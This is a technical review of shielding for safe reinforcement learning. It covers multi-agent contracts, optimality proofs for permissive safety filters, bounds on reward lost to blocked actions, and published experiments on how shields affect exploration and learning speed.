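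In the warehouse, none of the retained contracts is stricter than the global rule. Ordinary masks fail there because the blocking robot and the robot with the shelf may have to make compatible moves in the same step. Certifying the robots' promises together solved this without any additional promise.

Choosing the largest masks can stop agents from completing a task, as the food task shows. Two agents stand next to an item that they can only pick up together. An attempt by one alone fails, so a joint action is safe only if both load or neither does. A safe rectangle that contains "both load" can therefore contain no other joint action. A shield that selects the largest masks would pick a rectangle in which neither agent may load, and the agents would never collect the food. They need a contract that leaves each of them only the load action at the right moment.

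Adalat and colleagues therefore choose contracts by reward, using a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly favours those that pay well. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the team's average return. After trying every contract once, it picks the one with the highest score:

score = m + β √(log(1 + N) / n)

Here m is the average return under the contract, n is the number of blocks trained under it, and N is the sum of n over all contracts, or 1 if that sum is smaller. Older blocks count for less because a contract's value changes as the agents learn. With the published discount of 0.95 per block, a result loses half its weight after about 14 blocks. The second term is a bonus for contracts with little recent data. The algorithm switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode runs under one certified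 contract and stays safe.

For the food task, Adalat and colleagues set β to zero to avoid repeatedly training under contracts with low rewards. With this setting, the recorded average of an unused contract doesn't change, because its total return and its number of blocks shrink at the same rate. A block in this task has at most 5 × 25 = 125 steps, out of a million in a run. A contract that did badly when the agents had learned almost nothing may never be used again.

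The paper does not prove that the algorithm settles on the best contract, and its experiments hardly test this because each task has at most two stricter contracts.

### Rewards on six tasks

Adalat and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds, for a million steps per run. On the three tasks that allow ordinary masks, agents with contracts did better than agents with those masks and came closer to the reference, a central policy under a monolithic shield (Shielded-Joint-PPO in the paper).

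Although the paper covers six tasks, its evidence is limited because it shows the rewards only as smoothed curves and three runs are few. A curve close to the central learner's also doesn't prove that little is lost, because the central learner may itself fall short of the best safe policy, as the joint learner did in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon. This is less of a concern with only two or three agents.

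The other three tasks lack a true baseline of separate masks. Adalat and colleagues left out the ordinary shields in the warehouse and path tasks, and in the doors and plates task they used a substitute under which the runner cannot reach the goal. Comparing that substitute with the contract shows that some promise is necessary, but not how much behaviour a contract still blocks. They could have counted the joint actions each shield allows, since the monolithic shield ran on all six tasks.

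The path task shows why some rules need a promise from a particular agent. Each agent has a reserved route that has to stay clear, and the ordinary method makes the route's owner responsible for keeping it clear. But the owner cannot force a teammate off the route. The contract makes the teammate responsible instead, because the teammate can stay away.

### Finding the promises

Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand and call finding them "an art", though in both of their case studies the global requirement suggested a natural choice. Existing methods can learn such assumptions automatically for finished programs. Learning them for shields is harder, because the agents' behaviour is not yet fixed when the promises have to be found.

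Adalat and colleagues' search automates part of the work, but the designers of each task have to define the basic statements that its formulas combine, such as "this holder has not left its plate too early" or "this robot has given way in the queue". The formulas are short, so most of the content is in these statements. For the doors and plates, the program checked just two contracts.

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute promises directly from a game between two players who take turns. A promise by one player has to meet three conditions:

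- It is sufficient, meaning that the other player can reach its goal from every position where the two could reach it together.
- It is implementable, meaning that the player who makes it can keep it alone. Otherwise the other player could cause it to fail and then be excused from its own duties.
- It is permissive, meaning that it rules out no play in which the goal is met.

The algorithm finds such a promise in time proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of positions. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, extend this to two players, each with its own goal. In their example, one factory robot must collect material from a cell where another robot could stay forever, so its goal depends on a promise that the other will keep leaving the cell. Each player works out what it needs from its partner, the partner adds this to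 its own goal, and the process repeats until the demands are compatible. They prove that this process finds a contract whenever the two goals can be met together, and that the contract allows every play that meets both.

These promises avoid blocking safe actions only if the robots take turns. Suppose robot 1 moves first at the doorway and robot 2 sees what it did. Robot 2 can then keep a promise never to cause a collision by waiting only when robot 1 has gone in, so all three safe joint actions remain available. If both robots choose at the same moment, robot 2 can be sure of keeping that promise only by always waiting, which blocks (0,1) again.

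Automatic methods also need a model of all the agents together. Adalat and colleagues repeat their check on the combined states for every candidate contract, up to 12,001 times for a platoon with two controlled cars. Their training times leave out the time needed to build the library. Brorholt and colleagues used promises written by hand and needed only one small shield, shared by all nine controlled cars.

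## Blocked actions and the best attainable reward

Contracts let agents take actions that would otherwise be blocked, but a team needs only the actions that its best safe policy uses. The reward lost to a shield is therefore the drop it causes in the best attainable reward, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve under it. Whether and how quickly an agent finds a policy that achieves this return is a separate question.

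### Why a maximally permissive shield costs nothing

A maximally permissive shield does not lower the best return of a safe policy, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove. They work with a safety filter, which is a shield that replaces unsafe actions. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the winning region:

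- Whatever the agent proposes, the filter returns a safe action.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The agent trains in a filtered environment, where the filter counts as part of the world. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state through the best values of the states that follow:

V*(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ · expected V* of the next state].

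1. For a policy that must be safe, the maximum covers the safe actions in s.
2. In the filtered environment, it covers all actions, but each one has the effect of whatever the filter returns.
3. By the two conditions, the filter returns exactly the safe actions, so both maxima cover the same set and the two equations are identical.
4. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution. The best values therefore agree in every state.

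Therefore, if a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, running it with the same filter is safe and gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's. One filter works for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars and to drive fast circles inside a wall. One of their filters simulated the proposed action, followed by an emergency manoeuvre of up to 100 steps, and accepted the action only if the car could stop. Over five runs per task, the car had no accidents and earned at least as much as it did with the same learning algorithm and no filter. This does not test the theorem directly, because a learner without a filter could in principle copy any filtered policy, so if it earns less, it has not found its own best policy. How close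 the filtered car came to the best safe policy remains unknown.

### Where the argument fails

The proof assumes an exact model, a pure safety requirement, a comparison with safe policies only, and an agent that knows everything relevant about the past. If any of these conditions fails, a maximally permissive shield can lower the best reward the agent can attain.

Suppose a robot earns 10 by taking a shortcut and 6 by going the long way round. The model includes a gust on the shortcut that never occurs in reality, so the shield blocks the shortcut and the robot earns 4 less, although no correct shield for that model allows more.

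If the model is estimated from data, the loss in reward depends on how much data there is. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a set of possible values for each transition probability and compute a shield for the worst of them. They prove that this shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under all of these values. Suppose the shortcut's accident probability is really 0.08 and the limit is 0.1, but the data show only that it is below 0.14. The robot may then take the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.1/0.14 ≈ 0.71, so its best expected reward is about 8.9 instead of 10. Once the data show that the risk is below 0.1, the loss disappears. In their experiments, returns also recovered as the number of samples grew. Shields built from single best estimates could violate the safety limit.

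A learned filter weakens the guarantee further. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural filter for high-dimensional systems and includes a similar equivalence result, but notes that the result does not cover the deployed controller because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

The argument fails when the robot must eventually reach a goal, even if the model is exact. Suppose the robot at the door earns 1 for every step it waits and nothing after it goes through, but it must eventually go through. With γ = 0.99, longer waits bring the return closer to 100 without reaching it. A shield that allows 17 waits limits the return to about 16, and one that allows 170 limits it to about 82. Every such shield reduces the attainable return, but one that allows more waits always reduces it less.

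The theorem compares the shielded robot only with zero-risk policies, so it leaves out any reward the robot could earn by accepting a small risk. If the shortcut has a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, a zero-risk shield limits the robot to a reward of 6, the most any zero-risk policy can earn. An operator who would accept the risk loses 4. The theorem also does not apply to a robot that starts outside the winning region, where Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid failure with certainty.

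Memory matters when the rule refers to the past. Suppose a bridge can bear only one crossing, and in half of all runs the robot has to use that crossing for an urgent errand. Later the robot reaches a fork. The left branch leads to the bridge and gives a reward of 5 if the robot can still cross, and otherwise nothing. The right branch always gives 3. Both branches are safe, so the mask at the fork is the same in every run and does not show whether the bridge has been used. Without a record of this, the robot does best by always going right, for a reward of 3. With one, it can go left whenever the bridge is available and earn 4 on average. The shield needs this record anyway, so the designer can avoid the loss by giving the agent access to the shield's state.

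### Memory for a risk budget

With a richer memory, the result that shielding need not reduce the best attainable reward extends to limits on the probability of an accident. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety levels to the state and proves that an optimal policy under its shield leads to a safe policy whose return is close to the best possible within the limit.

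Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the extra memory as a violation budget, the probability of an accident that the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The shield allows the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities, is no more than the current one. Each state's budget must be at least the risk that the agent cannot avoid there.

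In the task with two shortcuts, an agent that is careful at step 1 keeps its whole budget and can take the second shortcut. If it takes the first, the risk of an accident uses up the budget, and it must be careful at step 2.

This seems to contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that, for some models, no safe shield allows every safe policy. In their example with the coin toss and two rooms, the budget avoids the problem because the agent must declare before the toss which room gets the budget. Both safe policies are then available, but an unmodified policy does not make this declaration.

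An error in the estimated risk can reduce safety instead of reward. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned risk estimate with a maximum error of Δ and limits the expected discounted cost of violations to d. If the agent starts with a budget of d + 2Δ, some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within d. But its true cost may be as high as d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1.02 above d.

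### A bound on the cost of blocking

A compositional shield can lower the best return because it blocks some safe joint actions. A short derivation from the Bellman equation bounds the loss.

Let V*(s) be the best value of state s under the monolithic shield. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking joint action a in s and then acting optimally under the monolithic shield. The gap of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is zero for an optimal action. Let g(s) be the smallest gap among the joint actions that the compositional shield allows in s, and let d be the largest g(s) over the states reachable under that shield.

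Consider the policy π that always takes the allowed joint action with the smallest gap. Its loss satisfies

V*(s) − Vπ(s) = g(s) + γ · expected loss of π in the next state.

If L is the largest loss in any state, then L ≤ d + γL, and so

L ≤ d / (1 − γ).

The best policy under the compositional shield does at least as well as π, so it loses no more than this. Agents without communication can carry out π if they all know the state.

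A shield can therefore block nearly every joint action without lowering the best attainable reward. If it allows only one of 25 joint actions in each state, and that action is optimal, d and the loss are both zero, although the agents no longer have any choice.

Blocking one action can also remove all the attainable reward. Suppose a robot stands in a hall next to a room where it would earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, being in the room has value 100 and going in has value 99. All other actions keep the robot in the hall and earn nothing. A shield that blocks only the move into the room reduces the hall's value from 99 to 0. The gap in the hall is just 0.99, because Q* for waiting is calculated as if the robot could go in afterwards. The robot incurs this gap at every step, and the bound, 0.99/0.01 = 99, is exact.

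The bound is much less accurate if the agent can avoid the gap or meets it only once. Suppose the task at the doorway ends when one robot has gone through, and the team earns 10 if that is robot 1, 9 if it is robot 2, and nothing while both wait. Waiting one step is then worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the gap for waiting is 0.1. In the table, 1 again means going through.

| Joint actions allowed | Smallest gap | Bound | Actual loss |
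|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0), (0,1) | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The bound is the same for the last two shields, although the loss under one is ten times the loss under the other. In both cases, the policy that picks the smallest gap at each step waits forever. Under the shield that allows (0,1), a better policy ends the task by accepting a gap of 1 once. If the robots take turns with the right of way, they lose at most 0.1, because robot 1 never has to wait more than one step.

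Applying the loss equation repeatedly shows that the loss of any policy under the shield is exactly the expected discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. The cost of the shield is the smallest such sum that any permitted policy can achieve.

### The gap as a penalty

The gap acts as a penalty whose size comes from the reward instead of the designer's judgement. Dräger and colleagues penalise a shield for each action it blocks, whereas the gap depends on the best action that remains.

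Suppose an agent makes a single decision among three actions with rewards of 10, 9.9 and 4. Blocking only the best action lowers the best attainable reward by 0.1, blocking only the second does not change it, and blocking both lowers it by 6. These reductions cannot be calculated by adding a fixed penalty for each blocked action, because the two penalties would have to be 0.1 and 0 and still add up to 6.

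Calculating the gaps requires V* and Q*, which means solving the task under the monolithic shield. Nobody can do this for large teams, so the bound is useful for understanding how losses arise but can rarely be calculated for a real system.

A similar calculation limits how badly an agent can do with the actions it has left. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, designed sets of recommended actions for people such as doctors, who choose a treatment themselves. They require the return to stay within a fraction ε of the optimum even if the person always picks the worst recommendation. Their simplest method allows an action if

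r(s,a) + γ · (1 − ε) · expected V* of the next state ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s).

Rearranging gives a gap of at most ε/(1 − ε) times the immediate reward. With ε = 0.05, an action that earns 1 immediately may have a gap of up to about 0.053, while an action with no immediate reward must be optimal. If the limit is fixed instead, so that every allowed action has a gap of at most d, always choosing the worst allowed action loses no more than d/(1 − γ).

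A learning agent needs only one good action in each state, but a doctor choosing from a set of options needs all of them to be good. In Milani Fard and Pineau's method, merging two near-optimal sets may also produce one that is not near-optimal, because a small loss of reward in one state can use up the margin for another.

### When a contract preserves the optimum

Adalat and colleagues argue that, if the goal is reward, a library of contracts should be judged by whether one of them still allows the best safe behaviour, rather than by the size of the masks. Their optimal-recovery theorem concerns a best safe policy π* that chooses one joint action in each state. A policy is compatible with a contract if, in every state it can reach under that contract, the masks allow every joint action it may take. If π* is compatible with at least one certified contract in the library, then the best return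 over all contracts in the library, and all policies compatible with them, equals the return of π*.

The proof is that every policy compatible with a certified contract is safe, so none can have a higher return than π*. Since π* is itself compatible, the best return cannot be lower either.

The condition, which they call representability, is easy to meet in principle. Masks that allow each agent only the action π* prescribes are enough, provided the contract's formulas can describe these masks and each agent's observations distinguish its own actions. The shield then permits a single joint action in each state and still preserves the optimum. For a rule about the past, the state must also record the relevant history. Otherwise, the best safe policy may need memory that π* lacks, as with the bridge.

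Meeting the condition on purpose is harder, because writing such a contract requires knowing π*, which the agents are supposed to learn. In the experiments, the formulas were at most two levels deep, and Adalat and colleagues do not show that any of their libraries contained an optimal policy. If π* is not compatible with any contract, the theorem gives no estimate of the loss, but the bound from the gaps does. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

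Mask size still matters somewhat if the reward is unknown when the engineer builds the shield, or if one shield is used for many tasks. A shield that permits only the best joint action for one task may be useless for the next. In the two-state example from the section on counting, the monolithic shield allows 18 joint actions in Near, and the compositional shield allows eight of them. If each of the 18 is equally likely to be the best, the probability that the compositional shield allows the best one is 8/18, or about 44%.

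The expected loss is much smaller than this suggests. Suppose the agents make one decision in Near, and the value of each joint action is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of n such values is n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.947 for 18 actions and 0.889 for eight, so blocking 56% of the joint actions lowers the expected reward by about 6%. The loss can be far larger if the good joint actions are exactly those that need coordination, because the values are then no longer independent of the masks.

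### Learning under one shield after another

If no shield contains every safe policy, a learner can try several in turn. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, do this for a robot that knows the probabilities in its environment but learns the cost of an action only by taking it. The probability of an accident must stay below a limit. As with the two shortcuts, choices that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of smallest conflicting combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states, so a complete list is impractical. They use the following loop instead:

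1. A solver computes a memoryless multi-strategy under which every policy meets the accident limit.
2. The robot learns under this multi-strategy, records the costs it encounters and finds the cheapest policy available.
3. The program calculates the lowest cost that any policy could have, safe or unsafe, using optimistic values for costs it does not yet know.
4. If the best policy so far meets the cost target or equals this lower bound, the loop stops. Otherwise the next multi-strategy has to block at least one action that the last policy uses, and the loop starts again.

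Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the loop eventually finds the best safe one among them. In the worst case, it has to go through all of them.

In the experiments, a robot avoided a janitor, a machine followed a line, and an explorer had to stay in contact with its controller over unreliable channels. The prototype tried to add actions to each multi-strategy until it could not safely add any more. The table compares the lowest cost of any safe policy with the lowest cost found so far.

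| Task | States | Lowest safe cost | After one round | After the last reported round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 (round 2) |
| Line | 455 | 716.0 | 717.1 | 716.5 (round 13) |
| Line | 625 | 966.0 | 968.2 | 966.7 (round 8) |
| Explorer | 823 | 54.5 | 113.3 | 57.3 (round 3) |
| Explorer | 1,495 | 72.9 | 163.1 | 78.2 (round 7) |

The first multi-strategy caused no loss in the janitor task and a loss of less than 0.3% in the line tasks, but it more than doubled the explorer's cost. The loss in reward can therefore be small or large even when a multi-strategy allows as many actions as possible. The lower bound on the explorer's cost was also almost useless, at 0.3 and 0.42, because never communicating has a low cost but is unsafe. The loop therefore could not detect that it was already close to the optimum.

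Junges and colleagues also found that highly permissive multi-strategies often leave the robot only a small part of the state space. A solver can allow every action in states the robot can never reach, so it can raise the permissiveness score by closing off part of the model, and that part may contain the goal. They suggest counting only reachable states.

The same loop would work for separate masks, which also lack a largest solution. At the doorway, it might start with the masks that let only robot 2 through, and the team learns to earn 9. The next masks must stop robot 2 from going through, so they can give robot 1 the right of way. The team then earns 10, the most any policy can earn, so the loop stops after two rounds.

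## Effects on exploration and learning speed

The best attainable reward is a ceiling. How close an agent gets to it, and after how much training, depends on which actions it tries along the way. Papers on shields often draw several conclusions from a single reward curve, but a shield can affect three outcomes separately:

- the states the agent visits while it learns,
- the number of steps it needs to reach a given return,
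- the return after convergence, when more training hardly changes the policy.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A robot earns a reward for crossing a corridor of ten cells. In each cell it has five actions: one moves it forward, one ends the episode in a crash, and three leave it where it is. At first it picks at random among the allowed actions.

| Shield | Allowed actions per cell | Average steps until the first reward |
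|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5,115 |
| Blocks only the crash | 4 | 40 |
| Also blocks two harmless actions | 2 | 20 |
| Also blocks moving on, in one cell | 2, and 1 in that cell | never reached |

The robot finds the reward fastest under the third shield, which blocks 20 safe actions that the second one allows. The last shield blocks only one more safe action, but the robot never sees the cells that action leads to, and its final return is zero. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor predictor of learning speed, which depends on whether the blocked actions were useful.

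The measured benefit of a shield also depends on whether it is counted in episodes or steps. Without a shield, the robot has only a 50% chance of getting past each cell before it crashes, so it succeeds in one episode out of 1,024. But its episodes last only five steps on average, because most end early in a crash. Blocking crashes reduces the episodes needed per success by a factor of 1,024, but the steps by a factor of only about 128. Reward curves plotted against episodes therefore make a shield look more helpful than curves plotted against steps do.

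### Why a shield can speed learning up

A shield reduces the number of actions to try and changes where the agent spends its time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three regions. Region A is safe but has no route to the goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of an accident. An agent that starts by choosing at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. If rewards are rare, A may look attractive for a long time because nothing bad happens there, and C may look even better if its successful routes are short.

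Their shield keeps the agent out of both A and C, so every episode passes through B. It can block A because its specification requires reaching the goal as well as avoiding accidents, whereas a pure safety shield would leave A open.

The speed-up is largest when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent earns nothing until it has completed most of the task. An agent that crashes after a few steps never gets that far, so it can learn only from the crash. With a shield, episodes last long enough for random actions to reach the reward occasionally.

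### Why a shield can slow learning down

A shield may force the agent to take a longer route, which delays both the reward and learning from it. In basic Q-learning, the first success changes only the estimate for the last step, and each further success carries the change back one more step. If the shield lengthens a route from 10 steps to 20, the agent therefore needs at least 20 successes instead of 10 before the estimate at the start changes.

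A shield can also prevent an agent from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing it. Suppose a shield's designer knows only that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action. If the true risk is 10%, the agent could find this out by trying the action, but the shield prevents that. Even a shield that updates itself from the agent's experience can therefore keep blocking an action whose risk is within the limit.

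Replacing unsafe actions also wastes samples if the learner credits the reward to the action it proposed. Suppose four of five actions are unsafe in some state, and the shield replaces each of them with the only safe one. The learner then has to learn five values for what is really one move, and each step improves only one of them. Every step would improve the same value if the learner credited the action the shield carried out. Crediting the proposed action need not lower the best attainable return as long as the shield stays on.

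Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, blame this crediting rule for the poor results of a precomputed shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. They also say the agent came to depend on the shield. In a lane-keeping task, the agent repeatedly let the car's momentum carry it almost to the edge of the road, apparently because it had learned to rely on the shield to steer it back. Their comparison does not test either explanation on its own, because the precomputed shield also used a different safety specification and, in lane keeping, a coarser set of steering actions.

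### Comparisons with an unshielded agent

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid tasks with sparse rewards, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The tasks include guiding a noisy robot past obstacles and reaching a goal while other robots move around. Most of the results come from agents trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps with REINFORCE, which updates the policy after each complete episode.

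In the obstacle task, an agent choosing at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. A hundred episodes of random play therefore give the unshielded agent roughly 1,200 steps of experience and the shielded agent 4,700, so part of the shielded agent's faster progress per episode comes from having more data. The shield also helped algorithms trained for a set number of steps, though two of the four, both forms of deep Q-learning, still struggled to find the best policy.

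In a task called Evade, a random agent reached its target in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, which shortens the average wait for a first success from about 100 episodes to about 13. After training, however, the shielded agent was only marginally better than the unshielded one. The shield rarely blocked anything, and when it did, another action was usually just as good. The collisions it prevented were also too rare to have much effect on the unshielded agent's average reward.

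Two further tests suggest that much of the shield's benefit depends on how difficult the tasks are. When the agent could see everything, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Intermediate rewards also sped up early learning, though they sometimes lowered the final reward. In both tests, the agent did better with the shield than without it.

Carr and colleagues also switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. The table shows the number of violations averaged over the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

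| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agent that lost its shield abruptly had no violations in its first 1,000 episodes, then 1,867 in the remaining 4,000, or in nearly half of them. It had learned to collect rewards but not to avoid the actions the shield had blocked. It still earned more than an agent that never had a shield, because it had already found the sparse reward. The agent whose shield faded out did almost as well as one with a permanent shield. Carr and colleagues conclude that even an overly strict shield can help in training, as long as a few later accidents are tolerable.

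Politowicz and colleagues build shields that block both unsafe actions and actions that cannot lead to the best return, which they call non-permissible. The shields block non-permissible actions using simple hand-written rules. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, if the pole leans more than three degrees and is still falling, the shield stops the agent from moving the cart away from the side the pole is falling towards.

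The agent with this shield learned the task in 200 episodes, whereas the unshielded agent had not finished after 500. In lane keeping, the shielded agent needed 40 episodes, while the unshielded one struggled to find a solution. In FlappyBird, a video game where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750. Agents in CartPole and FlappyBird have only two actions, so the shield chooses the move whenever its rule applies. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from the designers' knowledge of how to play. The plots stop at each agent's best performance, so they show how soon an agent reached its peak but not whether it stayed there.

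In FlappyBird, the agent learned fastest with a shield that simulated the effects of each action before allowing it. However, its final return was lower than with the permissibility shield or with no shield.

Neither study shows how much a shield hinders learning by blocking safe actions, because comparing shielded and unshielded agents also captures the other effects of shielding. Measuring this effect requires comparing shields of different strictness on the same task with the same learning algorithm.

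### Stricter and looser shields

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. The shield blocks an action if the probability of ever reaching the lava would exceed a threshold even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. The agent was trained five times with a threshold of 0.01, five times with 0.001, and five times without a shield.

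Agents with either threshold earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, so a tenfold difference in the threshold had no reported effect on learning. The stricter shield keeps the agent further from the lava, which is only a small handicap on a map with room for a detour. The unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. The learning curves come without numerical summaries, so they can't rule out a small difference. The comparison with no shield is also less controlled than the one between thresholds, because the shielded agents used a version of PPO that accepts masks and the unshielded agents used ordinary PPO.

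#### Mine pumps and submarines

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, study shields that repair their own specifications. GR(1) is a class of temporal-logic specifications in which the system must keep its guarantees as long as the environment meets the assumptions. The guarantees may include goals that the system must reach repeatedly. If the environment breaks an assumption, their method weakens that assumption, then a guarantee if necessary, and computes a new shield.

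One of their tasks is to run a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and high water and methane never occur together during training. Running the pump uses energy, whose price varies, and high water reduces the reward. The learner, a deep Q-network, trained for 200,000 steps under shields that enforced neither rule, one rule or both. The table gives the average training reward over ten runs, with its standard error.

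| Rules the shield enforces | Training reward |
|---|---|
| None | −883.1 ± 1.7 |
| No pumping with methane | −882.3 ± 1.4 |
| Pumping when water is high | −816.3 ± 2.7 |
| Both | −806.7 ± 1.8 |

(The paper's discussion of the learning curves swaps the names of the two single-rule shields. The table follows the paper's definitions, which also fit its explanation of the result.)

The agents that had to pump at high water learned much faster. Georgescu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which already favours low water, so the rule steers the agent towards actions that earn more reward. The methane rule did not do this and made no difference. Unshielded learning had not reached the best possible return, since even a fixed controller built from the two rules earned −850 without any learning. The advantage disappeared when methane and high water could occur together in testing. The unshielded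 agent then earned −672 and the agent with both rules −747, although the unshielded agent never kept to the rules.

This experiment varies strictness, but the extra actions that the stricter shields block violate a rule. The second task comes closer to testing the permissiveness loss. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. One shield uses both oxygen and depth, so it allows every dive from which the submarine can still return to the surface. A simpler, hand-written shield uses only the oxygen level. To be safe at any depth, it presumably has to send the submarine up early even when it is near the surface. A third shield assumes that oxygen runs out faster than it does in training.

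| Shield | Training reward | Episodes without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 ± 3 | 19% |
| Oxygen and depth | 224 ± 21 | 100% |
| Assumes faster oxygen use | 262 ± 33 | 100% |
| Oxygen level only | 377 ± 23 | 100% |

Georgescu and colleagues point out that agents learned faster and earned more reward with any of these shields, even a suboptimal one, than without a shield. They do not comment on the more surprising order among the shields. The agent with the crudest shield earned 68% more than the agent whose shield uses all the information, a gap of almost five standard errors. The result is suggestive, but it comes from five runs per shield, each of ten million steps. Only the more detailed shield's specification requires divers to remain reachable, so that shield may also block some dives that the crude one allows.

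#### A shield that learns its own model

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on strictness. Its shield is given the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities from the agent's experience. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the estimates and computes a new shield. An action passes if, even under the worst probabilities that fit the data, the agent can stay safe for the next h steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action passes, the shield allows those almost as safe as the safest one. The agent uses Q-learning, and each setting ran 100 times.

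This is the only one of the five studies that maps the states an agent visits. In one task, an ant must walk around a predator to reach its goal, and the closer it gets to the predator, the more often it slips towards it. Over 10,000 episodes, agents with the cautious shield found the goal but kept to a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and an agent whose shield knew the true probabilities spread out more around their routes. The agent whose shield used single best estimates of the probabilities hardly left the area where it started. The maps come from one run per method, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

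The adaptive method lets the agent ignore the shield when it explores, so that it doesn't get stuck. In one step out of 20, on average, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with picking at random from the allowed actions only. In some tasks the reward was about the same, because the first route the agent found was good enough. In the ant task and a task called Gravity, agents confined to allowed actions missed better routes because they stopped trying new actions once the shield had approved one route. Exploring outside the shield makes training somewhat less safe, and the benefit depends on whether the shield has blocked better routes.

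The experiments also varied the look-ahead h from 6 to 200 steps. A longer look-ahead generally makes the shield stricter, because risk accumulates over more steps. The table shows the final reward and, in brackets, the probability that an episode under the final policy is unsafe.

| Task | h = 6 | h = 25 | h = 50 | h = 100 | h = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 24.61 (47.1%) | 22.16 (21.5%) | 19.36 (13.2%) | 8.27 (4.0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |
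| Crossroads | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| Sinkholes | 48.50 (3.3%) | 56.31 (3.7%) | 57.12 (3.4%) | 57.05 (3.7%) | 57.18 (3.6%) |
| Ant and predator | 6.42 (3.1%) | 5.71 (4.2%) | 4.67 (4.9%) | 5.27 (4.4%) | 5.33 (3.1%) |

In Gravity, an agent gets more reward for visiting checkpoints closer to a gravity well that may drag it in. Reward and risk both fall steadily as the look-ahead grows, so most of the lost reward comes from avoiding risk. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long, and a look-ahead of 75 or less is too short to make it take the safe road. In the sinkhole task, a longer look-ahead raises the reward at almost the same risk.

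Gravity also allows a comparison at nearly equal risk. With a look-ahead of 100, the agent under the adaptive shield earned a reward of 8.27 and ended 4.0% of its episodes unsafely. The agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. Both shields follow the same rule, so the cautious estimates probably blocked routes that were safe enough and reduced the agent's reward by more than half. Changes to the adaptive shield during training may also explain some of the gap. After the first update, rewards dropped for a while in three of the five tasks because the agent in effect faced a different environment. Switching between contracts during training, as Adalat and colleagues do, could have the same effect on a team.

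How often the shield was updated affected the outcome, but not in a consistent direction. In Gravity, the agent ended with −2.32 when the shield was updated every 250 episodes and 12.92 when it was updated every 2,000. In the sinkhole task, the more frequent updates did better, with 78.71 against 57.93. Frequent updates may sometimes hurt because a shield computed from little data restricts the agent to the route it has tried most. In an aircraft-avoidance task, Brorholt and colleagues found that this could even make the final policy less safe. The frequently used route seemed safer than unexplored ones only because its estimates were more precise, and the shield then kept the agent on it.

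Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that returns rose as more data loosened the shield. But in Seaquest and the sinkhole task, agents did better under shields that were probably stricter. A stricter shield therefore has no fixed effect on final reward, and most of these papers report too little about learning speed to show how many steps it adds or saves.

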